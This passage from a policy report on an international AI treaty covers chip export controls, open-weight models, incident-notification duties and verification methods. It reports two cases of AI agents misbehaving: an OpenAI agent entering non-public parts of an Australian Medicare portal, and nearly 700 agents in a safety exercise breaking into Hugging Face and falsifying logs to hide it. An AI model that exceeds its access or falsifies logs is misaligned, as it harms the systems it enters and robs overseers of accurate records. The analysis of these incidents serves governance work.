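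The threshold for a large amount is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. That is 23 times the MIRI draft's cap on a training run, but less than a tenth of what a hidden site of just under 10,000 chips could do. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres without passing the threshold. It could not easily train one large model that way, because data centres that share a workload count as one, but it could run many copies of an existing model.

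The rule also exempts computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media, so someone has to check what the rented chips are used for. The rule's legal basis may be weak. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the office had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer, and had supported a bill to extend its powers.

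When one state runs a checkpoint, enforcement also depends on that state's diplomacy. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Under the new rule, Washington may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. China has promised countermeasures. A treaty could make such controls more predictable and give countries like Malaysia a say in them.

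Export controls cannot stop chips that a country makes for itself. Chinese chips were about a tenth as powerful as Western ones in 2018, but China's leading chip was later about a third as powerful as Nvidia's B200, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. As more countries learn to make good chips, a treaty would have to rely less on exporters and more on each member's register of its own data centres.

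### Model weights and open release

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model on their own computers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a fast internet connection in about 15 minutes, so customs officers could not find it. The developer has to guard the weights where it stores them. Border controls can help only by keeping out the chips a thief would need to run many copies.

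In January 2025 the United States tried to require licences for exporting model weights. The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. A licence requirement would also restrain only companies that intended to obey it. The government never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026.

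Open-weight models are the hardest case because nobody can recall one after its release. Users can remove its safeguards and pass on copies, so it can only be controlled effectively before release, in the developer's own country. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030 but would not hunt for existing ones. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so today only Beijing could make such a ban work. If the United States banned its companies from hosting these models, the files would still be available elsewhere.

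Rising training costs may make open release less common even without a ban. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, thinks Chinese developers are already retreating from open release. A government could still pay for an open model to weaken a rival's business.

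Epoch AI reports a four-month lag for open models. The lag is probably longer in hacking, judging by government tests of the open-weight Kimi K3. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that open models will match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in six to twelve months if trends hold.

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need six months to fix them. If open models catch up after four months, criminals can use them to attack hospitals for the remaining two. If open models take eight months, the hospitals can be ready in time, provided someone with access to the closed model tells them about the flaws.

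If a treaty set a ceiling only for closed models, open models would reach it about four months after closed ones and could then pass it. If the ceiling applied to both, everyone would eventually have a model at the ceiling with no safeguards. A treaty therefore needs a lower ceiling for publishing models than for training them, based on what ordinary defenders can withstand.

This gets harder with more states, because a single release undoes everyone else's restraint. If each state had a 5% chance per year of letting a forbidden model out, the yearly chance of a release would be about 10% with two states and 23% with five.

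The main objection to restricting open models is that it would concentrate power. Plan A tries to address this by publishing algorithms and sharing compute, but as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out, a government could adopt the ban without the parts that spread power.

### Paid access and what it is worth

Governments can cut off paid access more easily than anything else because the model never leaves the developer's computers. Anthropic could carry out the American cut-off of June 2026 by closing accounts. Keeping out a particular user is harder, because a person can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or buy access through a reseller. An intelligence service could easily do both. Heavy use is harder to hide. To train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation), a state would need to send an enormous number of questions.

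States without frontier models therefore have good reason to ask for guaranteed access in return for accepting controls on chips or open models. Leicht reports that when Anthropic first gave selected organisations access to Mythos in April 2026, all of them were in the United States, and that by late May a few American companies had a two-month head start. Leicht expects similar delays for later models and argues that the effects of these delays could quickly compound.

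A two-month delay does not compound by itself. If two countries follow the same path two months apart, the later one stays about 4% behind when both grow at 30% a year, and about 14% behind when both grow at 150%.

The gap widens if each head start brings a lasting gain, for example because early users win customers who stay with them. Suppose there are three major releases a year and each one puts the early country another 3% ahead. After five years, it is about 1.56 times (1.03¹⁵) as productive as the other. Leicht's argument is most convincing in fields where AI systems compete directly, such as financial trading and hacking, because how good a model has to be depends on the rival's model.

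A treaty could cap the delay, for example by letting a government keep a new model at home for 30 days and then requiring the developer to sell to approved customers in every member state on equal terms. Leicht reports that an American executive order already gives the government up to 30 days of exclusive use before a model's public release. Security fixes should reach everyone sooner, since sharing a repair gives away much less than sharing the model that found the flaw.

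Promises of access to AI are hard to enforce, so Leicht proposes backing them with data centres. A middle power would offer land, electricity or money for American data centres and receive exclusive access to the AI they run. If the United States broke the deal, it would lose computing power it had already paid for. This protects the host only partly, because an American company could stop running its latest model there and leave the host with chips and an older model. Hosting also brings military risk. According to Chatham House, Iran targeted American-owned data centres in the Gulf in early 2026.

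More suppliers would improve the terms for buyers. A state without its own models has to take what it is offered if there is only one frontier power, but it could threaten to buy elsewhere if there were three. Competition would also weaken safety rules. Chatham House warns that some countries could use a lack of safeguards as a selling point, and names Russia as a possible exporter of offensive AI tools. Treaty members would need to agree on a list of capabilities that none of them may sell.

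### Agents, ideas and people

An AI agent working abroad usually stays in its data centre and sends messages over the internet. A filter at the national border can't easily tell those messages from a person's, especially if they are encrypted. The state that hosts the agent can monitor the data centre, and the target can guard its own network, but an agent that rents computers in a third country may go unnoticed by both. Its home state therefore has to be responsible for restraining it.

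A state could protect itself by cutting its networks off from foreign ones, but Chatham House points out that shared systems discourage attacks because the damage can spread back to the attacker. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Chatham House describes as the work of Russian proxies against Ukraine, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide and also hit Russian companies. If each bloc used separate technology, an attacker would have less to fear from its own weapons.

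Ideas are much harder to contain than machines. Britain once banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but in 1789 Samuel Slater left for the United States, having memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery. His Rhode Island mill began spinning the next year, about twenty years after Arkwright's first mill. Keeping research secret can also alert rivals to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

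A delay can still be valuable. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a state that learned of every improvement a year late would need three times as many operations to train the same model. With a six-month delay, it would need 1.7 times as many. This is a problem for Plan A, because published algorithms would also help states outside the treaty and anyone with a hidden data centre.

A state could stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad only by restricting its citizens' right to leave, as East Germany did. A thin treaty should not require that. It could restrict the publication of a few especially dangerous methods and otherwise rely on controls over chips, which researchers need wherever they go.

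### Goods and robots

Customs officers can count robots and charge duties on them, but they can't tell by inspecting a product whether AI designed it. A medicine that AI discovered looks like any other medicine. Similarly, refined oil from genetically modified crops often contains no detectable trace of the modification, so the European Union's labelling rules depend on records kept along the supply chain. Rules on AI-designed goods would need the same kind of records from foreign factories, and companies would have an incentive to falsify them.

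Robots are also hard to classify as either goods or software. A robot can carry a model's weights, and its maker can change its behaviour after sale by sending an update from abroad. A country that inspected a robot only at the port would know little about what it could do a year later. The country could require updates to pass through a domestic server, but this would delay urgent repairs as well as unwanted changes.

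Tariffs can protect a country's home market but not its exports. If a neighbour's automated factories make cheaper machine parts, a country that refuses to buy them can still lose customers in other countries. States that compete for the same export markets may therefore press for limits on one another's automation, which would make the treaty thick.

### Could a state ban advanced AI at home?

A state that wanted no advanced AI would have to deal with all six flows. It could keep out large shipments of chips fairly easily, and a secret data centre would be easier to identify in a country that had no legal ones. It could also forbid hospitals, banks and employers to use AI and inspect their records. But it could not remove every open model already on its citizens' computers or stop people from using foreign services through a VPN. Without foreign help, the state could enforce the ban on organisations,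 but only partly on individuals.

An AI-free state's neighbours would have to make their AI companies refuse its customers. Foreign companies usually obey US orders to block American users, as *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* observes, but a small country can't make the same threats. The neighbours would also have to restrain their AI agents, warn of accidents and, if the ban covered imports, keep records of AI-made goods. In return, they could reasonably ask to inspect the AI-free state for hidden data centres, in case someone used the ban as cover.

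A state that abstains from a technology can still depend on its neighbours to use it safely, as Austria does with nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open their first nuclear power station. In 1986 Austria received some of the heaviest fallout from Chernobyl outside the Soviet Union, and later the Czech Republic opened a nuclear plant about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. Austria couldn't close the plant, but in 2000 it obtained an agreement on safety and the exchange of information. An AI-free state could hope for a similar agreement with its neighbours.

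Leicht argues that opting out would fail economically. A country that shut out the best AI would first have to protect its own AI companies, then the businesses that used their inferior products, and eventually much of the economy. Leicht says that Latin American countries that tried to isolate their economies in the 1970s soon failed, while Taiwan and South Korea succeeded partly because they planned to return to world markets and were growing faster than everyone else.

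This is a strong argument against isolation as a way to catch up, but a weaker one against isolation for a country that accepts falling behind. Leicht concedes that a protected economy could be stable and even keep growing. If its citizens valued human work more than relative wealth, they could reasonably choose it.

Security is the bigger problem. If the AI-free state grew by 2% a year and an equally large neighbour grew by 30%, the neighbour's economy would be about eleven times the size of the AI-free state's after ten years. Japan largely closed itself to foreigners in the 1630s and stayed that way for two centuries, until American warships, some powered by steam, arrived in 1853. An AI-free state would face AI-assisted hacking much sooner than that. To defend its networks, it would have to let its own security services use advanced AI or rely on an ally, so the ban would probably last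 only if it exempted defence or if the ally respected it.

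## What containment obligations would require of each state

AI in one state can endanger other states in two ways. A running system may do something nobody authorised, such as breaking into a foreign network, or a developer may build a system so capable that its existence threatens other states. Containment obligations would therefore require each state to keep running systems within authorised bounds and to keep capability below an agreed ceiling. Meeting one duty would not ensure the other, because a company could train a model above the ceiling in a sealed building and never let it send a message, while a model far below any likely ceiling could still break into a hospital's computers.

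Under the treaty discussed here, containment would mean that each state restrains the AI on its own territory. During the Cold War, the word meant limiting another state's influence. The American diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 for containing Soviet expansion, and the United States tried to do so for four decades. Export controls on chips are closer to Kennan's idea. Chinese leaders already accuse the United States of containing China, so a treaty text would do better to use another word, such as "control".

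A strict limit on computing is workable because a developer would not unknowingly perform 10²⁶ operations. A limit on ability is harder to guarantee because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, so a state could not honestly promise that no model would ever exceed the limit. It could promise that developers would test their models at fixed points in training, and stop and report if a result was too high. Other states would still need ways to check that developers did so.

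### A result or due care

A treaty can require a state to prevent a harm, so that the state breaks it whenever the harm occurs, or only to take due care, so that the state breaks it only if it does less than a responsible government would have done.

The oldest precedent is unclear about which of these applies. A private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes over farms and forests in Washington State. In awards of 1938 and 1941, an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 and set limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. The injured state had to prove the damage by clear and convincing evidence, but the tribunal said little about how careful the Canadian government had been.

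In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful but dangerous activities and require only due care. The space liability convention of 1972 is stricter and requires a state to pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground even if it took every precaution.

Requiring states to prevent harm, and to pay when they fail, works well when outsiders can't see how careful a state was, but only if they can trace the harm. Suppose a runaway AI system would do $10 billion of damage abroad, about as much as NotPetya did, and that precautions costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 10% to 4%. The precautions save foreigners $600 million a year on average, so a state that had to pay for all the damage would take them. If investigators can trace only a fraction q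 of such incidents, the precautions reduce the state's expected payments by only $600q million a year, and skipping them is cheaper when q is below one third. No state could pay for a true catastrophe, even if investigators traced it. A treaty therefore needs duties that apply before anyone is hurt as well as a duty to pay.

| When | Duty | What the state owes | Reason for that standard |
|---|---|---|---|
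| Before harm | License large training runs and risky tests | A result at declared sites, due care in finding hidden ones | A government can refuse a licence but can't search every building |
| Before harm | Secure data centres | Due care | No lock or filter is perfect |
| Before harm | Test the shutdown | A result | Holding a drill and repairing faults is within any government's power |
| During an incident | Give notice | A result, by a deadline | Sending a warning is cheap, and lateness is easy to prove |
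| During an incident | Stop the system | A result for systems at home, due care for copies abroad | A state can cut the power only on its own territory |
| During an incident | Help the victim | Due care | The useful help depends on the case |
| Afterwards | Investigate | A result, in the form of a shared report | Others can see whether the report arrived |
| Afterwards | Compensate | A result, however careful the state was | The victim can't inspect the other state's precautions |

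The leading AI power would object most to the last row, because it runs the most systems and would probably pay the most claims. If it refused, the treaty could use a middle standard instead, in which a state is presumed careless when harm occurs unless it proves that its precautions were adequate.

### When a laboratory's system is the state's responsibility

The International Law Commission's separate 2001 articles on state responsibility list the conduct for which a state is responsible. Courts treat much of the list as existing law. A state is responsible for its own organs even when officials exceed their orders, so it could hardly excuse an attack by its army's AI by saying that no general had ordered it. But the commission had people in mind, and lawyers could still dispute whether an act that no person intended can break a rule that depends on intent.

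A state also answers for a company that exercises public powers, such as running border checks, or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses because nobody had shown that the country controlled the operations in which they occurred. By that test, subsidising or owning a laboratory, or licensing its models, doesn't by itself make a government responsible for everything the laboratory's agents do.

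Existing law is a poor fit for a world of different economic systems. If a private American company and a Chinese state-owned company released identical agents that caused harm, the law might treat both companies as private, even though the Chinese government owned one of them. States could also avoid responsibility by making their laboratories nominally independent. A rule like the Outer Space Treaty's, which makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space, would treat all economic systems alike.

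A private act can become a state's own if the state later adopts it. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, though it found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Iran's leaders approved it and kept it going. A government that let a private laboratory's AI agent stay inside a foreign ministry because the agent was finding useful intelligence would be in much the same position.

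With several AI powers, it may be unclear which state is responsible for harm an agent causes. An American company could develop an agent that a Brazilian customer runs in a Malaysian data centre. Under the space liability convention, every state that launches an object, commissions the launch or provides the territory is liable for the whole damage, and those states divide the compensation among themselves. An AI treaty could likewise make both the state that hosts the agent and the state where its developer is based liable for the whole damage. The host should have the main duty to act, because it can switch the machines off.

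### Before harm

Under the articles on preventing harm, a state must authorise a hazardous activity in advance, after assessing the risk. It must also tell the states likely to be affected and normally wait up to six months for their reply. AI developers would find that wait hard to accept, since it is almost as long as the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. A thin treaty could require the authorisation and the risk assessment but shorten the wait to a few weeks.

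The articles are also limited to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". That description fits fumes and floods better than an AI agent reading files on a foreign server, so an AI treaty would need to name unauthorised entry into foreign networks as a harm in its own right.

A licence should cover tests and internal use as well as training. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the model that entered the Australian website was being used in an internal training and evaluation exercise. A law that regulated only products on sale would not have covered it.

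The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 offers a model for securing data centres. It governs trade in living genetically modified organisms, which, like AI systems, can multiply after they escape. Exporters need the importing country's consent before they first send an organism for release into the environment. The rules are lighter for "contained use", meaning work in a facility whose safeguards effectively limit the organism's contact with the outside. An AI treaty could likewise give developers more freedom inside data centres that meet a high standard of isolation. China has joined the protocol, but the United States has not.

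That standard should not be lower in poorer countries. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring deep-sea mining owe the same care, rich or poor. Otherwise, mining companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. AI companies could do this more easily, because a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere.

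Shutdown needs realistic drills because small failure rates add up. If operators stop 700 agents one by one and each attempt independently works 99% of the time, about seven agents will keep running, and the chance of stopping all of them is only about 0.1%. A drill should therefore test whether staff can cut a whole building's power or network connection. Hospitals and banks that depend on the building would need a backup, or officials would hesitate to order the cut.

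### During an incident

International law already recognises a duty to warn. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel killed more than forty British sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A state could similarly owe a warning about a dangerous AI agent on its territory, even if the state had no part in building or running the agent.

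The nuclear convention that followed Chernobyl requires a state to notify others of an accident "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to give its time, place and nature. Each member keeps a contact point open at all hours. Accidents with nuclear weapons are exempt, though states may choose to report them. Governments would probably want the same exemption for military AI, but an escaped military system is the kind another state would most easily mistake for an attack. An AI treaty could let states withhold a military system's purpose and design but still require them to confirm that it was out of control.

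The Cartagena Protocol requires a state to warn others when a release may lead a genetically modified organism to cross a border and do serious harm, without waiting for the organism to cross. Early warning is even more valuable for AI, because an agent can cross a border in less than a second.

The treaty would also have to set a threshold for reporting. OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a developer made a billion runs a year and one in a million crossed a foreign boundary, a duty to report each one would produce almost three notices a day, and governments would stop reading them.

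Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, named an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of incidents affecting nuclear command systems.

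These suggestions can work together if each has its own deadline. A state might have one hour to warn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, a few hours for one affecting hospitals or power, and 72 hours for an intrusion that did no apparent damage. Under Triolo's trigger alone, states would have to report a shopping agent's mistaken click as urgently as an attack on a power grid.

The state must also stop the system. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state that is breaching an obligation has to end the breach and, where circumstances require it, offer assurances that it won't happen again. If the agent has copied itself abroad, the home state can't switch off those copies, so it should give the host states whatever would help them find and stop the copies. A companion to the nuclear notification convention lets a state ask others for help, and they must quickly say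 whether they can give it. In an AI incident, the most useful help would often be the developer's logs, which the victim could use to find out what the agent had accessed or changed.

### Afterwards

Aviation has the best model for investigating AI incidents. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can take part. Investigators aim to circulate a preliminary report within thirty days and finish within a year. For AI, the victim's country could lead the inquiry, and the developer's country would have to provide records and staff.

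Including an investigator from a third power would make a cover-up harder. This matters most when the government owns the laboratory. The Soviet state owned and operated Chernobyl, so the government that owed the world an explanation also had something to hide. The American government might also protect a private company that its armed forces depended on.

Countries have rarely used the space liability convention. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Canada did not have to prove carelessness, but the case was unusually easy because nobody doubted whose satellite it was. Albania, by contrast, did not settle the Corfu Channel debt until the 1990s.

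Many AI incidents will cause little damage that needs compensation. If an agent reads a file, the victim may lose only a few days to the investigation, but can still reasonably demand an admission and an apology, which the articles on state responsibility call "satisfaction". In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Under the treaty, the American government would have owed an apology too.

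### The Medicare portal and a 72-hour rule

While researching medical spending, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Information Age puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

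European data protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. A similar rule would have brought the Australian notice forward by less than a month, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the incident.

| Rule | Notice due | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| No rule (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 58 |
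| Review of agents' logs within a week, then 72 hours | 28 June | 10 |
| 72 hours from the access itself | 21 June | 3 |

A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. The third rule avoids this problem and is much more realistic than the fourth, which a company could break without knowing that an incident had happened.

Even the date of discovery can be uncertain. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* gives both July and mid-August as the date. If OpenAI knew in July, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 3 August at the latest. The treaty should therefore define discovery as the moment when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, and require companies to keep records showing when that was.

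A faster warning would also have depended on someone reading it promptly. According to Information Age's timeline, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. Sending the notice through Washington first, with 72 hours allowed at each step, could have added another three days. The company should instead warn the victim and both governments at the same time.

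Under existing law, Australia probably had little to claim from the United States. OpenAI is a private company, nothing suggests that the American government directed the agent, and the damage was far below the "serious consequence" that the Trail Smelter tribunal required. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

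In November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for six binding safety requirements, including rapid reporting, and a new regulator that could impose heavy penalties, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. The government expects to introduce the bill in early 2027. But the official review behind the plan recommended only that the government "consider" time-bound reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports, and it set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so other countries can learn little from it about preventing a similar incident.

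The government is also considering an offence of "failure to prevent" AI harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. For AI, this would be the middle standard, between requiring a result and requiring due care. It would suit incidents like the Medicare one, because only the developer knows what precautions it took.

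A country can enforce its laws only against companies that have something to lose there. OpenAI, which wants Australian customers, sent an executive to answer questions. A foreign military laboratory or a company with no business in Australia would have much less reason to cooperate, so Australia would need the other state to promise to restrain them.

### What the duties would have changed at Hugging Face

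The July incident involved far more agents. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

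A licence for large training runs would have made little difference, because the agents were taking part in a test. A licence for risky tests might have helped if it had required an outside expert to check the isolation beforehand. Better isolation would probably have made the most difference, by keeping the agents from reaching the platform they attacked. Due care is a weak standard here, because OpenAI intended to isolate the agents and a regulator reading its plans might have approved them.

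OpenAI discovered the attack seven days after it ended, too late to stop it by shutting the agents down. The shutdown duty should therefore include alarms, and developers should store their logs where the agents can't alter them.

A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face by 23 July, a week after Hugging Face itself announced the attack. The notice would still have been useful, because until Hugging Face knew who was responsible, it could not rule out a hostile government. A state agency in the same position might have blamed the wrong country.

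OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That wasn't much slower than aviation's thirty days, but the outside investigators depended on the company's cooperation. A treaty would make the inquiry compulsory.

Because both companies are American, a treaty limited to cross-border harm would have treated the largest known incident of its kind as a domestic matter, and compensation and most of the notice duties might not have applied. A treaty should also require notice of serious near misses, since the next group of agents could have a foreign target.

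### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

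The agreement leaves most of the notice duty undefined. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes adds that the two sides have not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. An intrusion like the Australian one, into a health statistics website, might not have met that test.

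Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other.

A warning must also be believable. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A state that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. A warning is more convincing if the sender does things an attacker would avoid, such as stopping the agents at once, handing over their logs and letting the victim question the engineers.

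Each state would also need a duty to answer calls on the channel. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place in the form the two governments had promised. As of 17 November, they had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes. Two days later, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The leaders therefore did exchange views on AI, but neither government appears to have announced a working session of the dialogue, a definition of an incident or a date for opening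 the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The meeting produced an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had affirmed in published statements that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding covers more operations but is a weaker commitment, because it depends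 on one participant's account and leaves "major" undefined.

A channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out Australia, the country with the best-documented foreign intrusion of 2026. If every pair of powers built its own channel, five powers would need ten, each with its own thresholds, and smaller states would still be left out. A shared contact point like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would need only one line to each member. The American government may resist this. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Washington would most easily accept an office that only passed on warnings and had no power to judge them.

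## How states could check one another

A warning channel works only if governments tell the truth about their own AI. Many national rules already rely on developers' reports about their own systems, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports can't replace outside oversight. States that distrust one another need verification, a way to check that the others keep the agreement.

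*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a state's declared uses of compute are what it claims and checking that it has no undeclared uses, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent March answering questions from the public. Inspectors would have to confirm that the data centre ran the declared model, that the model has the properties the state claims, that this work accounted for all the month's computing, and that the state has no hidden data centre.

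Even a small share of unexplained chip time could be enough for a training run above a treaty's limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors can explain 99% of them, the other 1% is still enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which is more than twice the MIRI draft's cap on a training run.

Totals are also a crude measure. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the number of operations used in training, or the split between training and everyday use, would not stop covert development. This is a problem for a thin treaty, which states would sign more readily if inspectors only had to count things.

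### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation. Their proposal, a working paper without formal peer review, covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
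| Security features inside chips | A chip running something other than the declared program | Basic versions are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Taps on network cables | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Probably feasible at a data centre's outer boundary, harder inside |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | Needs new sensors, secure computers for the analysis and more research |
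| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an employee knows, including hidden sites | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict one another | Could start soon, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, secret purchases and private orders | Already in use, but other states can't easily check the findings |

Response times could help states check where chips are. If a chip answers a trusted server within a thousandth of a second, it must be within about 150 kilometres of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the weak point as the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. If a state extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

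A buyer also has to trust the chip's maker. In August 2025, when Washington was looking for ways to stop chip smuggling, Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors", The Spokesman-Review reported. A Chinese company can't easily check this claim. Baker and colleagues list comparing a finished chip with its published design as a problem researchers still have to solve.

Devices outside the chip avoid some of this difficulty because the parties can design and inspect them together. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (April 2026) estimates that network taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Traffic between chips inside the building is much heavier, so the parties would probably need to introduce taps there in stages.

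Inspectors could then re-run a random sample of the recorded work on a separate computer and compare the results. If they re-ran 0.1% of jobs, they would have a 63% chance of catching a state that had included 1,000 false ones, and a 99% chance if it had included 5,000. Sampling therefore takes little computation, provided that each job is small, because a single enormous job could do a lot of harm and still escape the sample.

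The comparison works only if the same program gives exactly the same result twice, and AI systems often don't. This problem now looks manageable. The American company Thinking Machines reports that exact repeatability lowers performance by about 5%, and DeepSeek reports a minimal loss. Judging whether the program was allowed is harder, because a state could disguise training as ordinary use. The parties could approve a list of programs and models in advance and treat anything else as a breach.

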